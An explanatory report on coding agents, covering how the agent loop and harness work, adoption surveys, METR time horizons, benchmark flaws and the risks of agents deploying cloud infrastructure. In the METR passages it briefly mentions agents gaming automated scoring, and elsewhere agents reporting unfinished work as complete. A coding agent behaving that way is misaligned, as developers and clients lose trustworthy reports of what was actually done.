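# Coding assistants that write, run and deploy programs: what junior developers can do with them and what oversight they need

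## From code completion to assistants that run and deploy programs

Coding assistants write code using large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and code and then produce more of it. The first widely used assistants suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. Current ones take an instruction in ordinary language, change files across a whole project, run the result, read the error messages and try again. Some also put the finished program on the internet. Programmers call this newer kind a *coding agent*.

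Code completion reached a wide public in June 2021, when GitHub (2021) released a preview of Copilot. Copilot used the code already in the editor to suggest whole lines or functions, and it worked best in a few popular languages, such as Python and JavaScript. The developer had to accept a suggestion before it entered the program. Chat assistants followed from late 2022. A developer could describe a problem to ChatGPT, or later to a chat window inside the editor, and get back a function with an explanation. But the developer still had to copy the code, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat.

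A coding agent does the copying, running and pasting by itself. That is mainly what sets it apart, as the underlying technology is the same. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of projects on GitHub, dates the early products to 2024 and the start of rapid growth to 2025. Adoption sped up at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, and again around mid-May, when several rivals arrived, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules. (This Codex is different from the 2021 OpenAI model of the same name, which was behind Copilot.) Adoption jumped again at the start of 2026, after more capable models had come out. According to *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey by JetBrains, which sells such tools itself, the tools professional developers used most at work by the summer of 2026 were Claude Code (39%), GitHub Copilot (21%), Codex (16%) and Cursor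 (12%).

### The agent's loop

A language model on its own can only produce text. A fairly ordinary program wrapped around it, called the *harness*, makes it an agent. The harness scans the model's output for requests in a fixed format, such as "open this file" or "run this command". It carries them out, adds the results to the model's next input, and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is over.

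Suppose a junior developer at a small web firm has a physiotherapy clinic as a client. The clinic already has a website and now wants a page where patients can book appointments. That takes a database, a program that stores records so that many visitors can read and change them at once. The developer opens a coding agent in the project's folder and types: add a page where patients can pick a free half-hour slot, save the bookings in the database, and make sure the tests pass. (Tests are small programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do.)

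This instruction is the developer's first chance to steer, and the model will fill any gaps in it with guesses. A more exact instruction also saves work, because the agent has less to search for.

The agent next reads the relevant parts of the project. The whole project may not fit into the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so the agent lists the files and opens those that look relevant, such as an existing page whose style it can follow and the file that sets up the database. Many teams also keep a guidance file in the project, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with the team's conventions and the commands for running the tests. The harness automatically gives this file to the model, so a senior colleague can shape the agent's work without being present.

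The model then sets out a plan to add a table for bookings, a form, and a check that the slot is still free. A developer who asks to see the plan first can correct it before any code exists, when a misunderstanding takes little work to fix. Limited evidence supports working in pieces like this. Robbes and colleagues cite a study of 19 developers using Cursor, which found that those who handed over a whole task at once did worse than those who split it up. The main obstacle was that the agent lacked project-specific knowledge.

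The agent then creates the table, the page and a few tests, and sends the harness a command to run the tests. Because commands can do damage, the harness may first show the developer the exact command to allow or refuse. One test fails because two patients who choose the same slot at the same moment both get a confirmation. The harness adds the failure message to the model's text. The model then revises the table so that the database itself refuses a second booking for the same slot, and all the tests pass when they run again.

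At that point the agent stops and reports that the booking page is ready. The loop ended because the model produced a message saying the task was complete. Nobody else confirmed this, and the agent had written the tests that passed. If neither the instruction nor the tests mentioned who may open the list of bookings, the list could be open to anyone who has the address, and the loop would still have ended the same way.

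A setting determines how much of this a person sees. A developer can approve every action, interrupt halfway with a correction, or set the harness to accept every request and come back when the work is done. Robbes and colleagues associate that last setting with "particularly trusting users", or with careful ones who have a large set of tests and a sandbox (an isolated environment that keeps a program from reaching anything outside it). Most people seem to keep some control. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in April 2026. In the results, published as *Agents on a leash* (2026), 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval.

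Some coding assistants no longer need a person to start each run. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) describes products such as Cursor Automations and Claude Code Routines, which start an agent on a schedule or in response to an event in the project, such as a new bug report. Someone has to set up the trigger, perhaps weeks earlier, but no one needs to be watching when the run begins.

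### From finished code to real users

The booking page now works on the developer's own computer, where no patient can reach it. In a well-run team, it must go through more steps before patients can use it.

The developer or the agent records the changes as a *commit* and opens a *pull request*, which proposes adding them to the shared project once they have been checked. In *code review*, someone other than the author reads the change and might ask, for example, who can see the list of bookings. Meanwhile, a *continuous integration* service automatically builds the project and runs its tests, as it does for every proposed change. These tests cover the whole website, including parts the developer never touched, so they might show that the new table broke an invoice page.

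Once a colleague merges the change, the team installs it on a test copy of the site with invented patients, and someone makes a trial booking. The change goes to *production*, the live system with real users and real data, only after this test. *Deployment* means putting a version of a program onto the machines that will run it.

A person could stop the booking page at any of these steps, but each is a convention that somebody has to set up, and a one-person project may have none of them. Agents can also take part in all of them. They write commits and open pull requests, some tools comment on other people's code, and an agent with the right credential (a key or token that lets a program act on a service in someone's name) can deploy. So the same developer and agent could go from instruction to live website in an afternoon without anyone else looking at the work.

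*Vibe coding*, the loosest way of working, means describing the program you want in words and accepting the generated code without reading it closely. People can do this with any coding agent, but some products are more or less designed for it. Lovable, Replit and v0 let people who may not program at all describe an app and publish it from the same screen. Stack Overflow reports that in the April survey, use of Lovable and of Replit had each grown by 22 percentage points since the year before.

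Professional developers appear more cautious about using AI to deploy and run software than to write it. Among those who build software with AI, 67% mainly use it to generate code in areas they already know and 61% use it to debug, while only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

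### How researchers score generated code

Many studies of coding assistants report *pass@1*, the share of tasks for which a model's first attempt passes a set of tests. Researchers were already using the measure in 2019. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which described the original Codex model, adopted it and gave a more stable way to calculate it. Earlier work had mostly compared generated code with a reference solution, which is a poor guide because two programs can look quite different and do the same thing. The Codex paper used tests instead, partly because human developers judge code that way.

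The general form is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers passes. Suppose a model gives *n* answers to a problem and *c* of them pass. Then the estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. The fraction is the chance of drawing *k* answers that all fail. For *k* = 1 the whole expression shrinks to *c*/*n*, the plain share of answers that pass. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

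The choice of *k* greatly affects the score. On one of the paper's example problems, a single answer from Codex had a 0.17 chance of passing, while ten independent tries would include at least one success about 84% of the time (1 − 0.83¹⁰). But someone then has to pick out the good answer, and a developer who can't tell which one it is gains little from the other nine, which is the reason to report pass@1. For a coding agent, one attempt usually means one complete run of the loop, including any failures and revisions along the way, so an agent's pass@1 measures something rather different from a 2021 model's. Neither score covers anything the tests leave out, so the clinic's booking page could pass every test and still show its patients' names to strangers.

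### How many people use coding agents

There are two ways to find out, and both have problems. One is to look for traces. Agents often sign their commits as co-author, and guidance files like AGENTS.md are visible in the project. In February 2026, Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 active GitHub projects with at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and 10 stars (GitHub's version of a "like"). They found traces in 22.20%. Because developers can switch the signatures off, they also made a higher estimate. Only 61% of projects with agent files had visibly agent-assisted commits. If the same share of agent use is visible in other projects, the true figure would be 28.66%. They call this "a very rough approximation", which seems right. The lower figure is more reliable, since hand checks of about 1,200 flagged items found very few clear mistakes.

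The growth in coding agent adoption is more certain than its level. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects used coding agents in mid-October 2025. A follow-up from the same research project, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), put the share at 26 to 33% by early April 2026. Among the 12,794 projects it examined that began after late August 2025, the share was 72 to 76%.

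This last figure may be too high. A project only a few months old that already has 100 commits is unusually busy, and agents make projects busier, so the sample may lean towards agent users. Many of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents. A single trace is also enough to count a project as an adopter, though projects in this group often used agents much more than that. Of the new projects with visible agent files, 41% had agent marks on more than a fifth of their commits, about twice the proportion among older projects. The figure may also miss some agent use. Commits with no agent mark added a median of 29 lines in the new projects, against 10 in the old ones. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people suddenly started writing that much more by hand, and suspect unmarked agent work.

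Agents appear in a smaller share of individual changes than of projects. Amplifying (2026), a small firm that tracks coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub, in data up to 1 December 2026, and found signs of an agent in 17.8% of them. This is consistent with the project figures, because a project that uses an agent occasionally can still produce most of its pull requests without one.

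Surveys, the other way to measure use, give much higher figures. In May to July 2026, 90% of the professional developers in the JetBrains survey used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% did so daily. The survey had more than 15,000 respondents, weighted to resemble developers worldwide. In April, Stack Overflow had found 59% using agents at work at all, up from 31% in 2025, but its respondents included students, researchers and executives. People also choose whether to answer Stack Overflow's surveys, and regular visitors to the site are more likely to see them, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out. The exact percentage is uncertain, but it is fairly safe to conclude that most professional developers now use a coding agent regularly.

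### Who counts as a junior developer

A junior developer is a programmer in the first few years of paid work. Many studies of coding assistants recruit students instead. Others recruit people who are new to a particular library (a package of ready-made code that programs can use), some of whom have programmed for years.

The difference affects what an employer can conclude from the results. A student may not yet know what a good database table looks like, while an experienced programmer who is new to a library knows this and lacks only the names of the right functions, which are among the easiest things for an assistant to supply. A typical experiment also gives neither group a live system they could break or a colleague to review their code, so it can't show how a new employee would handle either.

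Surveys at least reach people in paid work, and they suggest that career stage affects how people use these tools. Early-career and mid-career developers may turn to AI first for help, while experienced ones still go first to the technical documentation, according to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026). In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the largest group, 48%, trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. The clinic's booking page is easy to verify for someone who has built a few, but the junior developer in the example may be building one for the first time.

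## How large a software task an assistant can finish

Big tasks are hard for a coding agent partly because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a task takes *n* steps and the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it gets the whole task right is then *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.98 and *n* = 20, that is about 67%, so the agent gets about a third of such tasks wrong.

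Running the code helps because the agent can then find some of its mistakes and fix them. Say the tests catch 80% of mistakes and the agent repairs every one they catch. The chance of a lasting mistake at any step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of getting all 20 steps right rises to 0.996²⁰, or about 92%. Tests matter more as the task gets longer:

| Steps in the task | Chance of success without tests | Chance of success with tests that catch 80% of mistakes |
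|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 92% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 13% | 67% |
| 200 | 2% | 45% |

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 2% of steps, and any uncaught mistake ruins the task. Without tests, its chance of success falls to 50% at about 34 steps. If tests let it catch and fix four in five mistakes, that point moves to about 173 steps, so the agent can take on tasks about five times as long. Evidence from real models roughly fits this. The 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes AI models' progress on longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

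The arithmetic leaves out a lot, most importantly errors that no test looks for. It gives every mistake the same 80% chance of discovery, but tests catch most mistakes of the kinds somebody anticipated and hardly any others. On the clinic's booking page, for instance, no number of test runs would reveal that strangers can open the list of bookings, because no test checks for it. Many security flaws are of this kind. The problem is worse when the agent writes the tests as well as the code, since it may build the same misunderstanding into both.

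Mistakes aren't independent either. If the agent misreads the request at the start, many later steps will be wrong too. A repair can also break something that worked before. But an agent sometimes notices a mistake without any test, because a later step fails. So the formula helps explain why feedback matters, but we can't use it to predict whether a particular task will succeed.

### Measuring tasks in human time

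The steps in a real programming task are hard to count. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's size by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. For most tasks, the average time of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. (The average is a geometric mean, which very slow attempts affect less.) METR then runs the agent six times on each task and scores the results automatically. People check the runs in which the agent may have gamed the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits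 a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, not of how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

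The newest results come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on 20 November. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, so progress has sped up. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimization tasks.

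METR needed the new tasks because models had outgrown the old ones. On its page about the older set, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports, for example, that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set had few very long tasks, and that for many of those METR had only a guess at how long a person would take.

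The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But people differ greatly in speed, and a systematic error as large as that difference would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If this also applied to the new 27-hour figure, the true value could be between about 12 and 62 hours. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test and that might affect the doubling time too.

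The same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed the 2-to-30-minute range some time ago, so it can't explain their recent gains.

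### What a 50% success rate means in practice

Twenty-seven hours of work is more than three working days, so an agent that can finish a task of that size does far more than complete lines of code. But someone who hands over such a task can expect the agent to fail about half the time, and it may report that the work is complete when it isn't.

Trying a failed task again helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. METR examined GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. Over six runs per task, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have the same result all six times. So the 50% success rate that defines the horizon mostly reflects a mixture of tasks the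 agent can do and tasks it can't. Developers can learn over time which are which, but newcomers to the work don't have that experience yet.

Whether delegating a task saves time also depends on how long the result takes to check. Suppose a person would need *T* hours to do the task, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and checking its work takes *v* hours. If the person has to start over after a failure, the expected human time is *v* + (1 − *p*)*T*, so delegation saves time only when *v* is less than *pT*. For a 27-hour task with a 50% chance of success, the check must take less than 13.5 hours. That often seems achievable, and a failed attempt may still produce something useful. But the calculation holds only if the check finds every failure, and a junior developer who couldn't have written the program may not be able to check it that well.

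Many uses need a success rate far above 50%. METR also reports 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them accurately. As a rough estimate from the step arithmetic, an agent that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under 9 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes.

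METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. The human times are for a capable person who doesn't know the project, such as a new employee or a freelancer, so a colleague who has maintained the clinic's website for years might finish a "27-hour" job in much less time.

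They also do worse when the work requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. AI companies can train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best where a program can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics. Some of a junior developer's work is easy to check in this way, such as whether the booking form saves a record. Whether the clinic's receptionists will find the page usable is harder to judge.

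### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

Automatic checks can be wrong even for code, as SWE-bench, the most widely used coding benchmark, showed. It dates from 2023 and uses real problems that users or developers reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the report and the project as it was before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests then check whether the problem is gone and whether everything else still works. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that experienced engineers had checked for fairness.

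OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, mostly in the tests:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix with any other name failed.
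- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. One original fix had solved three problems at once. The benchmark described only one of them but tested for all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had struggled with. Still, 59.4% of the 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. The best models were then solving 80.9%, so faulty tests may account for a large part of the remaining 19%.

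The second reason was that models had been trained on some of the answers, since the projects are public and their code and fixes end up in training data. OpenAI used one model to test what three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could recall about the problems. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a short piece of its description. A model that has memorized such details can pass even an unfair test, because it can supply the function name the test requires. Higher scores could come from better memory of the benchmark as well as from better programming.

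OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs that models had memorized the answers. But *Separating signal from noise*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Even experts with plenty of time seem to find it very hard to write tests that accept every correct program and reject every wrong one, so a developer who asks an agent for "a few tests" should not expect better ones.

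### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Tests can also make agents look better than they are, though so far the errors in them have mostly made agents look worse. Code can work and still duplicate a function the project already has, ignore its conventions, or be too tangled for the next person to change safely. A maintainer (someone responsible for a project and what goes into it) would send such code back. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, reports that maintainers rejected half of the agent-written pull requests that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality and breaches of convention.

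Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to test whether a project's maintainers would merge an assistant's code. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers made tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what would be fit to merge. The benchmark grades code with tests and a rubric of criteria that a reviewer might apply. Cognition says this gives 81% fewer false positives (changes that pass but should be rejected) than SWE-Bench Pro.

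Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that version 1.1 gave each criterion a weight and averaged the score over five attempts. An attempt got zero if it failed any of the criteria marked as "blockers" or if the agent had looked up the solution online. Cognition reported the plain pass rate separately.

The benchmark's main score averages rubric points, so it doesn't measure what share of the changes maintainers would merge. When Cognition introduced the benchmark, it found that even the most capable models struggled to meet the maintainers' standard. The tasks are demanding and come from established projects, so an assistant would probably do better on a simple booking page.

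Records of real pull requests support this. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite a study by Li and colleagues of 456,000 pull requests from five coding agents across 61,000 projects. The agents submitted their changes faster than people did, but maintainers accepted a smaller share of them. This is weaker evidence about quality than the study's size suggests, because people may give agents different kinds of work and some maintainers may reject AI-written code on principle. In a one-person project, the owner may accept an agent's work without reading it, which raises the acceptance rate. The study also dates from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

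### Results from work inside companies

Companies have begun to publish how well agents do on the company's own work, rather than on tasks designed as tests. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Even within this one company, success depends greatly on the kind of work. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs (the long computations that produce a model), but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

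*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from such data that time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. At 80% success, Naam's estimates of METR horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap with OpenAI is even larger for the best models on 1 September 2026, with an estimated METR horizon of 26.7 hours and an OpenAI horizon of roughly 12 minutes. Naam derived the METR figures from a general index of AI capability rather than measuring them, and critics have questioned whether that index is suitable. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. The exact ratios are therefore doubtful, but METR's own findings would lead us to expect a large gap between clean tests and messy work.

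OpenAI's figures also suggest that length is only part of what makes real work hard. By the step arithmetic, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks should complete 80% of tasks lasting a little under an hour. If it reaches 80% only on tasks closer to 12 minutes long, it must be failing many short tasks for other reasons, perhaps because it doesn't know something that everyone on the team knows.

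In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the group's index of AI capabilities.

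## Calling services and deploying to the cloud

Most coding benchmarks end when the code works on one machine. The clinic's booking page also has to send patients a confirmation, usually through another company's email service, and run on a computer that patients can reach. Both require the agent to act on systems outside the project's folder.

### How an agent reaches an outside service

The harness gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. One tool might run a command and another might send an email. The model asks to use a tool by making a *tool call*, which names the tool and fills in its inputs. If the tool uses an outside service, the harness carries out the call by sending a request to the service's API (application programming interface), the set of requests the service accepts from other programs. The harness then passes the reply back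 to the model.

When the agent tests the clinic's confirmation email, the model produces a call with an address, a subject and a message. The harness sends these to the email service along with the clinic's credential. The service finds the credential's account, checks that the account may send email, sends the message and replies with a reference number. If the credential has expired, the service replies with an error message instead, and the agent can ask the developer for a new credential.

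The harness can add the credential after the model produces the call, so the model doesn't have to receive it. But developers often keep keys in a project file or stay logged in to a service on their own computer, and any command the agent runs may be able to use those keys or that login. The service usually can't distinguish the agent's requests from the developer's. So an agent using the developer's own cloud login can do anything the developer can, including deleting a database, unless someone gives it a more limited credential.

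Sometimes the agent gets no reply from a service and doesn't know whether the service carried out the request. Trying again might send a second email or charge a card twice. Many payment services can ignore repeats, but only if the program attaches a unique number to each request.

Many tools now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI models to other software. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) used it to connect agents to a running system that they had to repair. Three of the connections only supply information: performance measurements, logs, and the paths that individual requests take through the system. Another runs commands that can also change the system. Between 60 and 72% of the agents' tool calls were read-only commands, and the agents ran about 19 to 28 of these before making their first change.

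### Infrastructure as code

To put the booking page online, someone could create a server and a database by filling in forms on the website of a cloud provider (a company that rents out computers and storage) or by typing commands. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that both methods result in a series of API requests to the provider.

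*Infrastructure as code* adds a layer on top of these requests. The developer or the agent writes files that describe the servers, networks and permissions, and a tool works out which requests will create them. Colleagues can review the files like any other code. The most popular tool, Terraform, had 62% of the market in 2025, according to Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*. For the booking page, the process would go roughly like this:

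1. The agent writes configuration files that describe a server, a database, and a rule that only the server may connect to the database.
2. It runs a validation command, which finds misspelled or impossible settings.
3. It runs "terraform plan". Terraform compares the files with its *state file*, a record of what it has created so far, and with the current condition of those resources. It then lists what it would create, change or destroy.
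4. Someone approves the list, and "terraform apply" sends the requests to the provider. An agent can also run this command without asking anyone, if its settings and credential allow it.
5. Terraform records the result in the state file.

The preview in step 3 is the natural place for a person to check the work, but it covers only the resources that Terraform manages. Suppose the site slows down and a colleague moves it to a larger server through the provider's website. The configuration file still has the old size, so the next "apply" will shrink the server. If the colleague had created a second database by hand, Terraform wouldn't list it. Engineers call this mismatch *drift*. Yang and colleagues' interviews at a large cloud provider suggest that it often starts with urgent repairs, when there is no time to edit the files.

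Agents can help update Terraform files to match the deployed infrastructure, but not reliably. Yang and colleagues created 372 cases of drift, or mismatches between the two, in five real Terraform projects. An ordinary Claude agent updated the files correctly on 49% of first attempts, while a system they built for the task did so on 80%.

Even for resources it manages, Terraform can't detect every error in advance. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) describes errors that appear only at the planning or applying stage, such as requesting a server type that the provider doesn't offer in the chosen region.

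Other people and agents may also be changing the same system. In an example from Li and colleagues, one agent has to delete a virtual machine (a simulated computer that the provider rents out) for good, and another has to delete and rebuild it. If the second agent deletes the machine first, the first agent's request fails because the machine is already gone. The first agent keeps trying, and deletes the replacement as soon as the second has built it. Neither agent has made a coding mistake, and the error messages don't show that another agent is at work.

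### Build-and-host platforms

Platforms such as Lovable and Replit do much of this work. The developer describes the booking page in a chat window, and the platform's agent writes it in an online workspace. If the page needs a database, the platform creates one and gives the program a credential for it. When the developer clicks a button to publish, the platform copies the program to its own servers and gives it a web address. The developer doesn't need to write an infrastructure file or choose a server.

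This helps a small clinic because the platform's engineers maintain the servers and have already made many of the decisions that a junior developer might get wrong. But they can't know who should be allowed to see the clinic's bookings, so access still depends on what the developer asks for and what the agent generates.

The developer also needs to check whether the published site and the workspace share a database. If they do, an agent that clears out "test" bookings while fixing a bug will delete real ones.

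*Vibe Code Bench* (2026) comes fairly close to testing this way of working. Models must build 100 complete web applications from written descriptions, in a sandbox with common services such as databases, logins, payments and email. Another AI agent then tries to use each application in a browser, following scripts that total 964 across all the applications and contain more than 10,000 steps. This tests whether a new application works, but not whether the model could safely update one that already holds three months of bookings.

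### Why deployment differs from writing code

Suppose that after those three months the clinic asks for its database to be encrypted. The agent adds one correct line to the infrastructure file. The file passes validation, and the website passes all its tests. But some cloud databases can be encrypted only when they are created, so Terraform's plan is to destroy the old database and create an encrypted one. If the agent applies this plan, the clinic loses its bookings. Undoing the edit to the file won't bring them back, so the clinic needs a backup.

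In an empty cloud account, the same file would have created an encrypted database and done no harm. Nobody can tell from the file alone which will happen, because the result depends on what is already running. The preview lists the replacement, and an experienced engineer would probably stop the deployment at that point, but a junior developer may not know that "replace" means losing the data.

Other errors appear only after launch. The new database might take a minute to start, for example, while the website times out after ten seconds and crashes. Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built problems like this into the test programs in *FDE-Bench*, including slow starts and memory use that gradually climbs. They point out that well-formed files can describe a system that never becomes healthy.

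Even inspecting a live system can damage it. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task to recover a database whose latest changes are still in a separate log. Opening the database before copying the log can erase information needed for the recovery. Of 18 combinations of agent and model, 13 made this kind of mistake at least once.

### Benchmarks that check only the files

Testing infrastructure code without deploying it is much cheaper. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models this way on 100 tasks. The researchers work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the tasks use its Cloud Development Kit, which lets developers describe infrastructure in an ordinary programming language, in this case Python. The kit turns the description into a template that lists every resource to create.

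In each task, the model gets an existing project, with 10 files on average, and an instruction to extend it. One task is to add permissions that let a function send WhatsApp messages, transcribe speech and use certain AI models. Automated tests then check that the template has the right resources, settings and connections, without creating anything in the cloud.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34% of the tasks at its first attempt. Tarasova and colleagues also gave seven of the models a second attempt after a failure, with detailed error messages and, in one version, pages from the AWS documentation. These are the results for five of them:

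| Model | One attempt | Second attempt with error messages | Second attempt with error messages and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 64% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2 | 32% | 56% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 40% | 33% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24% | 43% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18% | 48% | 26% |

All 20 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so we can learn little about current models from these scores. The large gain from a second attempt is more interesting, since today's agents routinely get error messages. Most errors were in syntax, often a wrong property name, which is easy to fix once it is identified in a message. However, Tarasova and colleagues warn that the messages sometimes contained the exact value a test required, a hint that a developer at the clinic's web firm would not have.

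*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) reports a newer test that also runs Terraform's preview. Each of 186 answers must pass validation, then the preview, and then a check that the planned resources match the request. GPT-5.4 passed all three on 62.4% of tasks at the first attempt. Of its 70 failures, 28 passed validation and the preview but failed the last check. A clean preview is therefore weak evidence that the files describe what the developer wanted.

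As in the AWS tests, help made a large difference. The older GPT-4o went from 41.4% to 70.4% when it could look up the documentation, and to 84.4% when it could also retry up to three times after an error. Jouini then showed it the text of the final check, and it reached 93.0%. Many of the remaining failures therefore came from requirements that the instruction had left out.

Trial deployments may help even more. Khan and colleagues built a system in which several specialized agents write Terraform files, deploy them in a sandbox and use any errors to correct the files. With GPT-5, the system scored 74.02 on an earlier version of the same benchmark, compared with 54.90 for GPT-5 with retrieved examples and documentation. Without feedback from deployment, the system's score fell to 56.93.

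### Benchmarks that start or repair a running system

FDE-Bench has 136 tasks in which an agent writes or repairs the files needed to run a given program. When the agent finishes, the benchmark shuts down whatever the agent has started and rebuilds everything from the files in a clean sandbox. An agent that got the program going by hand, without recording how, gets no credit. The score for each task is

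*s* = 0.25 (*b* + *br* + *bre* + *brc*),

where each letter is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The system has to build (*b*), become ready and stay ready (*r*), behave correctly when other programs use it (*e*), and meet the rest of the specification (*c*), such as a ban on unprotected passwords. Because of the multiplication, a system that never becomes ready gets no more than 0.25, however good the rest of its files are.

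The seven models completely solved between 52.9% and 75.0% of the tasks. They failed most often at readiness, which accounted for 110 of the 313 failures. All the models did better at repairing a broken setup than at creating one from nothing, by 30.7 percentage points on average, although the two groups contained different tasks. In an extra test, Ding and colleagues had a practicing engineer direct one of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, on 25 tasks. Together they solved 23, while the model alone solved 18. The test involved only one engineer, but it suggests that skilled supervision can still improve results.

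*DeployBench* (2026) requires agents to install research software on a new machine rented in Google's cloud. Hidden scripts then check the machine's final state.

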